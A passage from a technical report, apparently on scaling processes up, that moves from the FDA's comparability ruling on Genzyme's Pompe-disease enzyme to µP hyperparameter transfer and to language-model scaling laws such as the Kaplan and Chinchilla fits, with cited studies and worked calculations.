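On 1 August 2014 the FDA removed Lumizyme's restrictions and found the 160-litre and 4,000-litre products "chemically and biochemically comparable", as quoted in BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* (2014). Genzyme's *United States Pompe Community Update, August 1, 2014* (2014) lists the evidence as biochemical analysis and a trial of infants in Taiwan, with supporting evidence from ADVANCE. European regulators had approved the 4,000-litre product based on physical and chemical comparisons with the 2,000-litre one. In the US, chemical tests had raised doubts about comparability in 2008, and the FDA also had clinical data when it settled the question six years later.

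The later finding concerned 4,000-litre material, whereas the FDA's 2008 objection was to 2,000-litre material, so the finding does not show that the agency was wrong. Genzyme reported that the two materials matched, which makes it likely that the original difference was harmless too, but nobody ran a trial large enough to prove it.

The FDA's caution made treatment harder to get for some adults. After the 2008 decision, Genzyme closed its free programme to new patients (Genzyme, *US Myozyme Manufacturing Update*, 2008), although doctors could still ask about adults in critical need. Enrolment did not reopen until December 2009. For those adults, the alternative to the 2,000-litre product was often no treatment, so even a somewhat weaker enzyme would probably have been worth having. For infants, who could get the 160-litre product, uncertainty about the 2,000-litre product was a better reason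 to wait.

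## µTransfer: learning rates tuned on a small model and used on a large one

µP (maximal update parametrization) holds the best learning rate nearly still as a model widens by rescaling the initial weights and learning rates of its different parts. µTransfer is the practice based on it: the developer tunes a narrow proxy model, then copies its settings to the target run without tuning the target at all.

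Many companies use µP or a variant of it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Command A among the language models developed this way. It adds that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest the use of µP.

### Why the best learning rate falls as a model widens

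Each layer of a language model takes in $n$ numbers, where $n$ is the width, and computes weighted sums of them:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, x_j$$

The weights $W_{ij}$ are parameters that start out with random values and signs, so the $n$ terms mostly cancel and their sum grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Developers therefore give the initial weights a variance of $1/n$, which makes a typical weight about $1/\sqrt{n}$ and keeps the size of $y_i$ at about 1 for any width.

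Training breaks this balance. Most developers of language models use Adam or its variant AdamW, optimizers that divide each weight's gradient by the recent size of that gradient. Each weight then moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. For a single training example, the gradient of $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $y_i$. Adam's first step therefore changes $W_{ij}$ by $-\eta$ times the sign of $g_i x_j$. If the model now sees the same input again, its output has shifted by

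$$\Delta y_i = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|$$

These terms all have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and the shift is proportional to $\eta n$. To keep the shift the same at every width, the developer has to make $\eta$ proportional to $1/n$.

Suppose the inputs have an average size of 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. At width 256, one step shifts the output by about 0.26, a quarter of its typical size. At width 8,192, the same learning rate shifts it by 8.2, eight times its typical size, and training will probably fail. The second model is 32 times as wide, so it needs a learning rate of 0.001/32, or about 0.00003.

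Under standard parametrization, the default in most software, a single learning rate applies to the whole model. The developer could divide that rate by 32, but some parts of the model, such as the embedding layer, don't add up $n$ inputs. This layer is a table that gives each token its $n$ starting numbers. If a training step changes an entry by $\eta$, the layer's corresponding output changes by $\eta$ at any width, so a rate 32 times smaller makes the embeddings learn 32 times more slowly. Any single rate is therefore wrong for some part of a wide model, and the best compromise changes with width.

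Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured this drift in *Tensor Programs V*. In small image-classification networks trained with plain gradient descent, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network performed very badly on the widest or made its training diverge (the loss shot up and did not recover). They saw the same kind of drift in language models trained with Adam. At width 8,192, the µP model reached a lower loss than the standard one even when each used its own best learning rate, which makes sense if standard parametrization updates the embeddings too little.

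### The rules

µP gives each part of the model its own correction. For the move from width 256 to 8,192 with Adam, one version of the rules is:

| Part of the model | Initial variance | Learning rate | Multiplier on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| Hidden layers | Divided by 32 | Divided by 32 | None |
| Output layer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Divided by 32 |
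| Attention scores | – | – | Divided by 32, if each head is 32 times as wide |

The output layer turns the last hidden layer's $n$ numbers into a score for each possible next token. Each score is also a sum over $n$ inputs, but here µP divides the sum instead of shrinking the learning rate.

Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. Each attention head computes a score for two tokens by multiplying $d$ pairs of numbers and adding the results. Standard practice divides the score by $\sqrt{d}$, which is right if the numbers are uncorrelated, as they are at the start of training. Training makes them correlated, so the sum grows in proportion to $d$, and µP divides by $d$ instead. In a model with four heads, $d$ rises from 64 at width 256 to 2,048 at width 8,192. If the developer widens the model by adding more heads of the same size, $d$ stays the same and the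 score doesn't grow.

µTransfer is easy to implement incorrectly, so Yang and colleagues recommend a quick test. The developer trains models of several widths for a few steps and checks that their activations are about the same size at every width. If the activations grow or shrink steadily with width, the implementation probably has a mistake.

### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

The best-known test of µTransfer used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues cut the width to 256 to make a proxy model with about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller. They trained it 467 times with randomly chosen settings, including the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion, compared with 300 billion for the target run.

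With compute proportional to parameters times tokens, the search cost this fraction of the target run:

$$\frac{40\times10^{6}\times(350\times 4\times10^{9}+117\times 16\times10^{9})}{6.7\times10^{9}\times 300\times10^{9}} \approx 0.065$$

Yang and colleagues give it as 7%. In the random search, 101 of the 467 runs diverged, so the search also partly showed where training starts to fail.

The resulting model had a validation loss (its loss on text held out from training) of 1.98, against 2.03 for a baseline newly trained with GPT-3's original settings. On most ability tests it performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. But some of the improvement over the baseline may come from two other differences between the runs. Yang and colleagues mistakenly used an older form of attention in the baseline. They also trained the µTransfer model in the more precise 32-bit number format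 because it kept diverging in the original 16-bit format, and they lacked the resources to retrain the baseline in 32-bit.

Smaller tests give cleaner evidence that the µP rules themselves matter. On a translation task, Yang and colleagues tuned a model of 4 million parameters and copied its settings to one of 40 million. The larger model's training diverged under standard parametrization. With µP, its median translation score was 35.33, compared with 35.00 when they used the same compute to tune the larger model directly. They also tuned a 13-million-parameter proxy for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters. The copied settings gave BERT-large a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings, and copying without µP again caused divergence.

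### How narrow the proxy can be

µP's theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but a developer needs to know whether width 256 is enough. In language-model tests, Yang and colleagues found that settings generally transferred if the proxy had a width of at least about 256, 4 layers, a batch of 32 sequences, sequences of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. They also advise against shrinking everything in proportion. Very small attention heads made the results of a search noisy, so the proxy's heads should keep a size of about 32 even if this makes them large for the model.

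µTransfer is useful only because the best learning rate stabilizes at a much smaller width than the loss does. The proxy must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the target's, but if its loss matched too, there would be no reason to train the target. Yang and colleagues had no explanation for this difference and called it a theoretical puzzle.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a precise condition for "fast" transfer. Suppose the loss at width $n$ differs from its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, and the best learning rate differs from its own limit by an amount proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. The loss is roughly quadratic near the best learning rate, so a learning rate error proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ raises the loss by an amount proportional to $n^{-2\beta}$. Transfer is fast if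 this increase shrinks more quickly with width than the $n^{-\alpha}$ gap in loss, which means $\beta > \alpha/2$.

They prove that this is also the condition for transfer to beat direct tuning on a fixed budget. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, there is one setting to tune, and the compute for a run grows with the square of the width, then 100 times more compute shrinks the remaining gap in loss by a factor of about 6.3 with direct tuning and 10 with transfer. If $\beta$ is 0.5 instead, the two methods improve at the same rate.

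µP doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on an artificial task under µP. The best learning rate looked stable up to width 8,192, then moved abruptly, so that the old value was clearly wrong for wider networks. A developer who had swept several widths below 8,192 would have seen no warning. The network is a toy, and nobody has reported such a jump in a real language model trained under µP in the work discussed here, but it shows that a long flat stretch isn't proof.

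Ghosh and colleagues suggest that transfer is usually fast because most of the fall in loss comes from changing the weights in a few dominant directions. Progress in those directions is nearly the same at every width, and it determines the best learning rate. Extra width adds improvement in many other directions, but these hardly affect the best rate. Measurements on language models of several widths trained with Adam fit this account. With Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, the improvement was spread over many more directions, so the account may not apply. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that learning rate transfer across width has been formally proved only for networks without nonlinear steps, a much simpler case.

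### Weight decay

The 1/n rule comes from analyzing a single training step on a single example. Kosson and colleagues measured whole training runs of language models with up to a billion parameters and found that the rule's main assumption fails soon after training starts.

The assumption is about alignment, meaning how closely a layer's weights, or the changes to them, match the pattern of its inputs. In the derivation above, the changes match the input perfectly, while the random initial weights match it only by chance. A change therefore has about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much effect on the output as existing weights of the same size. In the measurements, this ratio quickly fell to about 1 at every width. One reason is that Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens and widths of at most 6,144, so the change that would help any one token was only a small part of the combined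 change for the whole batch. Another is that after enough steps the weights consist mostly of past changes, and match the inputs about as well as new changes do.

Once this has happened, a wide layer needs the same percentage change in its weights as a narrow one. µP gives the wide layer a smaller change, which is right for the first steps but too small for the rest of the run. At width 256, a learning rate of 0.001 changes a typical initial weight of 0.0625 by 1.6%. At width 8,192, µP's rate of 0.00003 changes a typical weight of 0.011 by 0.28%, which is 5.7 times less.

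Weight decay can fix this. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and in the usual software the fraction removed is the learning rate $\eta$ times a weight-decay setting $\lambda$. Eventually the shrinkage balances the growth from training, and the percentage change per step settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If a developer divides $\eta$ by 32 and leaves $\lambda$ alone, the wide model's changes stay 5.7 times too small. If the developer also multiplies $\lambda$ by 32, the product is unchanged, and the percentage change settles at the same level in both models. Researchers had already found by experiment that learning rates transfer well only when $\lambda$ is adjusted in this way, which is known as independent weight decay.

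Independent weight decay therefore gradually cancels the slowdown that µP imposes on the wide model, leaving a gentler start to training. Developers already use warmup, raising the learning rate gradually at the start of a run, so Kosson and colleagues tried replacing µP's scaling with a longer warmup. A steady rise over the first half of training didn't work well. For a model 16 times as wide, an exponential rise from a rate 16 times lower transferred about as well as µP, though it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

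Learning rate and weight decay interact, so separate ranges for the two don't describe what drug regulators call the design space. A developer who carries over the proxy's learning rate but keeps the software's default weight decay may end up outside that space. The quick test of a µP program wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only the first few steps, when the assumption still holds.

### The embedding layer

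Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which of µP's rules accounts for its benefit. Their baseline was standard parametrization with every learning rate divided by the width. µP differs from the baseline in four ways: a higher learning rate for the embeddings, a higher one for the small rescaling layers between the others, smaller initial weights in the output layer, and the new attention scale. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these changes.

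The embedding learning rate accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Raising it in the standard model removed the instabilities and made learning rates transfer about as well as under µP. Lowering it in the µP model brought the instabilities back.

Kalra and Barkeshli also proposed three measures of how well a method transfers: how closely a simple formula fits the loss across widths and learning rates, whether an error in the learning rate does more or less harm as models grow, and how much higher the method's loss is than the best alternative's at very large widths. A method that does well on one measure can do badly on another. For example, weight decay made the losses easier to fit, but it made errors in the learning rate more harmful when the amount of data grew in proportion to the model.

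This result appears to conflict with that of Kosson and colleagues, who trace µP's benefit to a gentler start in the hidden and output layers, because the two groups used different baselines. Kosson and colleagues compared µP with leaving the hidden layers' learning rate unchanged, whereas Kalra and Barkeshli had already lowered that rate and adjusted the weight decay to match. Kalra and Barkeshli's result shows that a developer who lowers the hidden layers' rate must also avoid lowering the embeddings' rate.

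### Depth, training length and new designs

The original theory covers width alone. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that learning rates also transferred reasonably well across depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, within the ranges they tried. But the best scale for the initial weights did not transfer well across depth, and in one common arrangement of layers, nothing did so reliably. They did not expect µP to transfer settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, because the right amount depends on how much data there is.

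Depth raises a similar problem. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, so a model with more layers makes more additions. *Don't be lazy* (2025) introduced CompleteP, which scales down each layer's addition in proportion to depth, so doubling the number of layers halves the multiplier on each addition. Some earlier rules also kept the best learning rate steady across depth, but they left layers in the lazy regime, in which, as Lavie and colleagues explain, a network's internal representations barely change during training, so the extra layers do little. CompleteP avoids this, and it reached the same results with 12% to 34% less compute than the best previous method.

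Training length is a bigger gap, because developers usually train larger models on more data. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model with 208 million active parameters trained on between 10.4 billion and 166.4 billion tokens. The best learning rate followed

$$\eta^* = 24.27\, T^{-0.32}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. It fell from about 0.015 to 0.006 over that range. Earlier work with AdamW, on different models and data, had found the same exponent.

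If that exponent also applied to the 2022 GPT-3 test, the best learning rate for 300 billion tokens would have been about 2.5 times lower than for 16 billion. Yang and colleagues compared proxy runs of 4 billion and 16 billion tokens and saw no important difference. But the formula predicts only a 1.6-fold change between those lengths, and their random search covered a thousandfold range of learning rates, so they could easily have missed it. They suspected that unusually aggressive settings had contributed to the divergence in the 16-bit format.

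The same work combines several corrections in a system called HyperP, which works with a variant of Muon. After every step, HyperP rescales each hidden weight matrix to a fixed overall size. Weight decay then has almost no effect, so the developer no longer has to tune it. The developer tunes a single learning rate on the smallest model and uses a formula to adjust it for other widths, depths and numbers of training tokens. In the largest test, of $6\times10^{21}$ operations, a model trained with Muon and an extended version of µP needed 1.58 times as much compute to match HyperP. Even this test used only about 1/6,000 of the compute that a run with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need.

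HyperP also covers some changes to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks (experts). The same learning rate still worked when the number of experts per token or the share of experts in use changed. HyperP does not cover batch size, although Kosson and colleagues' measurements suggest that the ratio of batch size to width matters.

New architectures need their own rules. Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, had to derive them for a design that replaces standard attention with a running memory. Learning rates transferred across width with these rules but not under standard parametrization. A developer who invents a new kind of layer can't assume the table above applies to it, and new layers can also cause their own instabilities.

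Some researchers think the learning rate is the wrong quantity to transfer. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that runs with different learning rates and different controls on weight size had nearly identical loss curves whenever the ratio of learning rate to weight size was the same throughout training. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) also argues for transferring an effective learning rate, one that takes weight decay into account. Using an effective learning rate resembles ICH's advice to state a limit as a shear rate instead of a stirring speed. It would give developers one quantity to track instead of several, but they would still need to work out how it should change with model size, batch size and data.

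### Fitting a formula instead

The main alternative to µP is to keep standard parametrization, find the best learning rate at several small sizes, and extrapolate the trend. *Dobb* (2026), a paper on an optimizer, used sweeps at four smaller sizes to choose a learning rate this way for models of 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters. The method doesn't require a theory of why the best learning rate changes with model size. But Kalra and Barkeshli point out that the sweeps take a lot of compute and that the trend may not continue beyond the sizes tested.

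Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches on mixture-of-experts models. For the fitted formula, they tried seven learning rates on models of 550 million, 1 billion, 2 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained each on about 120 billion tokens, and extrapolated the losses to 500 billion tokens. The result was

$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}$$

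where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. The exponent for data is close to the 0.32 found for HyperP, even though the optimizers and models differ.

For µTransfer, the researchers tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy on about 200 billion tokens and applied published extensions of µP for mixture-of-experts models, depth, weight decay and training length. They then trained 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter target models on 500 billion tokens with each method. The fitted formula produced higher scores on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese at both sizes and throughout training.

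This result is serious evidence against µTransfer as developers would use it today, but it's hard to tell which part failed. The 4-billion-parameter target differed from the proxy only in width and training length, so the depth rules can't explain why µTransfer did worse there. The cause might be the rule for training length or the version of µP for mixture-of-experts models. The distances were also short, which should favor the formula, since fitted trends are usually most accurate close to their data. The largest target had 4 times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula, whereas in the 2022 GPT-3 test the target was 168 times the size of the proxy.

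Zhou and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for the embeddings, the hidden layers and two other parts of the model, and gained almost nothing. This seems to contradict the finding about embeddings, but the narrow range of widths may explain the difference. Their models kept the same proportions, so the 3-billion-parameter model was only about 1.8 times as wide as the smallest, and a problem that grows with width would have been hard to detect.

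### Comparing optimizers across sizes

Mistakes in transfer can also mislead a developer choosing between recipes. If the learning rate suits one optimizer at the small size and another at the large size, their ranking may flip only because of poor tuning. A fair comparison needs a near-optimal learning rate for every optimizer at every size, and good transfer rules make this practical.

Some advantages seem to depend on model size. Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the advantage of newer optimizers shrinks as models grow, so a small test would exaggerate what a developer gains by switching. By contrast, in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, HyperP's lead over the Muon baseline grew steadily with compute. Two architectural changes improved the loss less and less in larger runs but still made training more stable. A developer who judged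 them by loss alone might drop them just when the added stability was becoming useful.

### What µP keeps constant

µP resembles the engineer's practice of holding power per volume constant. In both cases, someone identifies a ratio that matters to the process and adjusts the settings to preserve it. For µP, the ratio is the change in a layer's output at each step divided by the size of that output. µP has an advantage here, because a tank has one impeller speed and several quantities that depend on it, whereas a model can have a different learning rate for each layer. Standard parametrization is closer to the tank, with one setting that can't suit every part.

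The analogy with drug manufacturing doesn't extend to the product. A drug maker scales up to get more of the same medicine and worries about any difference between the small and large batches, whereas a developer scales up to get a different model, one that predicts better and can do more. µP keeps the pace of learning similar in the two models but provides no information about what they learn. Its derivation uses the width of the layers and the form of the optimizer's step, not the content of the training text.

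Some properties of the finished model can transfer. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) extended µP to a setting that controls how uncertain a model's predictions are. Choosing this setting on a public model with 1 billion parameters and using it on one with 7 billion raised prediction error by less than 0.0001 on average across ten tasks. The paper also showed that a small network can sometimes be used to make decisions for a larger one, such as when the larger one should decline to answer. The guarantee for such decisions applies only when both networks are wide enough for their predictions to be close to a common limit. If the larger model can do a task that the smaller one can't, their predictions on that task are not close, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

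## Scaling laws: predicting the loss of a large run from small runs

µTransfer gives a developer a learning rate for a large run, but it doesn't predict how low the loss will be, or how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more training data. Developers answer both questions with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the losses of small runs and then extend to larger ones. Salk extended his straight line in the same way, though an AI developer can at least measure the loss of the finished model and find out whether the forecast was right.

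### The formula and a prediction

The best-known scaling law is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss at the end of training, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have the irreducible loss $E$, because the start of a sentence doesn't fully determine how it continues. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. All five constants come from the fit.

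Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of these runs, whose losses they recovered from the colours of a published chart. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, their constants give

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 \approx 1.974$$

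A model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens comes out at 1.8172 + 0.4912 + 0.4973, or 2.806. The large run uses about 30,000 times as much compute and removes 84% of the loss that training can remove. (The loss is in natural-logarithm units. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-2}$, about 14%.)

### A small error in the irreducible loss

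The irreducible loss $E$ makes up 65% of the total for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one, so the largest term in the target run's loss is hard to estimate from the proxy runs. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate of $E$.

Suppose that the true value is 0.03 lower, and that a developer has measured the loss at 100 million and 1 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter. A curve with the lower $E$ can still pass through both points if the rest of the loss falls slightly more slowly with size. Treating that remainder as a single power law gives these predictions:

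| Parameters | Refitted law | Curve with $E$ lower by 0.03 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.439 | 3.439 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 2.530 | 2.530 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 2.131 | 2.121 | 0.009 |
| 100 billion | 1.955 | 1.938 | 0.018 |
| 1 trillion | 1.878 | 1.855 | 0.023 |

Between the two measured sizes, the curves never differ by more than about 0.003. Beyond them, the gap grows towards 0.03. The loss falls so slowly at this scale that even this small gap means the second curve reaches a loss of 1.878 with less than a fifth of the compute of the first. Which curve is right therefore matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether a bigger run is worth the money.

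The published constants show the same effect. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit put the irreducible loss $E$ at 1.6934. For 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 2.804, almost exactly the same as the refitted version. For 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, it gives 1.795, which is below the refitted irreducible loss and therefore impossible for any model according to the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues trace the difference to an error in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them and therefore stopped searching too early. The same mistake made the original confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

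### Opposite advice on model size and data

The formula also tells a developer how to spend a fixed budget. Compute $C$ is about $6ND$, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Replacing $D$ with $C/6N$ and finding the lowest loss gives

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and the model and the dataset should grow at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the optimal number of tokens per parameter scales as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. With the refitted constants, this ratio falls by only about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute.

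*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the first influential answer, which was very different. It recommended training very large models on fairly little data and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Model size was to grow as compute to the power 0.73, and data as compute to the power 0.27. With a million times more compute, the recommended model would be about 24,000 times larger, compared with 1,000 times larger under an exponent of 0.5.

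Developers followed the first answer for about two years. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest models of the time, most of which had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens whatever their size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
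| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test the new advice. It used about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's previous model, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on nearly all the other tests. It also used a newer optimizer and a slightly different mix of text, but those changes are unlikely to explain such a consistent gain for a model a quarter of the size.

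The refitted formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the earlier advice wasted. For Gopher, the term for model size is 0.050 and the term for data is 0.132, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little data. A model with 46 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would have reached the same loss with half of Gopher's compute.

Even the 2022 work could have led developers astray if they had relied on its formula alone. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants call for about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, whereas the refitted ones call for about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best size in two other ways, without using the formula, and both pointed to about 20. (Many developers now go well past 20 on purpose, because a smaller model costs less to run once it is finished.)

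### What had gone wrong in the small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues' main explanation for the disagreement was plausible but turned out to be mostly wrong. They attributed it to learning-rate decay, which means lowering the learning rate during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its methods step by step, using more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed like this:

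| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The vocabulary doesn't shrink with the model, so even a tiny model has a large output layer. Leaving that layer out of the count understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

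The learning-rate warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so a small model could use up its compute budget before the warmup ended. Small models therefore appeared to need more data than they did, which made the need for data seem to grow more slowly with compute than it did. The batch size of about 500,000 tokens caused a similar problem, because the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

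Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by simulation. They used the 2022 formula to simulate models in the size range of the 2020 study and left out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. The exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. To check this, they trained five models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. For the same runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

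The two explanations partly overlap. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for their batch size. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73 through counting alone. Porian and colleagues also explain the 0.88, which the warmup affected.

All of these mistakes hurt the smallest models most and the largest hardly at all. Because the errors weren't the same size at every scale, they changed the slope of the fitted line instead of only shifting it up or down, and the change looked like a real effect of scale. As with the overpowered laboratory mixer, the small process differed from the large one in a way that nobody had allowed for.

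Another weakness of Kaplan and colleagues' formula for loss was that it had no irreducible term, so it predicted that the loss would eventually fall to zero. Pearce and Song show that such a formula fits well over the range of small models in the 2020 study, so the missing term was hard to detect from the data.

### Forecasts that came true

With these problems under control, developers have predicted the loss of some very large runs well. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the most famous. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted

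$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where $c$ is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of its early results, and tested it on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The final loss matched the forecast closely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek similarly predicted the loss of a model with 67 billion parameters from small proxy models. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026), the proxy models used a thousandth of the large model's compute, and the prediction was accurate.

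Companies have more reason to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed, so these two successes don't show how often the method works. Both companies also predicted the result of scaling up a single recipe. König and colleagues report that predictions often fail when the recipe changes, for instance when the training data mix is different. They add that experiments on proxy models alone can never establish that a finding will hold at the target size, so someone has to check it on a larger run.

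The formula has done less well in tests on past runs than in the two forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but that when some of the larger runs are left out of the fit, its predictions for them get worse as the gap in compute between them and the fitted runs grows.

The usual way to fit a scaling law starts from a few thousand guesses at its constants, improves each one and keeps the best. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied this method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the resulting curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

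Some of this disagreement came from poor fitting. The usual method left an error 2% to 180% larger than the smallest possible. But better fitting doesn't always solve the problem, since two curves fitted to an artificial dataset differed by a factor of 75 even though both had errors within 1% of the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose an algorithm that finds the range of forecasts from all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. This range conveys the uncertainty better than a single number, but it still assumes that the formula has the right shape and that the trend continues.

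A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, so OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss closely even though forecasts of compute are this uncertain. In the worked example, a difference of 0.023 in loss corresponded to more than a fivefold difference in compute. A forecast that looks almost perfect on a chart of losses can therefore be a poor guide to how much compute a better model will need, or to which of two similar recipes will perform better.

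*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends keeping some of the larger runs out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts them. It also advises looking for patterns in the errors, since a consistent drift can mean that the trend is changing. Porian and colleagues ran such a test with a 901-million-parameter model, using about three times the compute of their largest earlier measurements, and its loss lay on the predicted curve. In their other experiments, where they had not tuned the optimizer for each size, the loss curves extrapolated poorly.

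### Are very small models any use?

Experiments on the smallest models use the least compute, but scaling laws fitted to them have a bad reputation. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 19 provided their analysis code, a little over half described how they fitted the curve, and there was no agreement on how far it is safe to extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey as finding that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

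Lourie and colleagues tested whether size was the cause. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million and 134 million for validation, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. A 4-million-parameter model trains in less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so they could do more than 800 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. Each run used a random combination of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size, warmup and weight decay.

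They then asked what would have happened with less tuning, by fitting the law to the best of only a few combinations at each size:

| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A clear law, but imprecise predictions |
| 256 | An accurate law |

The other choices they varied mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all produced a reasonable scaling law. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and training length halved the squared error on the test models, and learning-rate decay reduced it by 98%. A scaling law was still recognisable without either.

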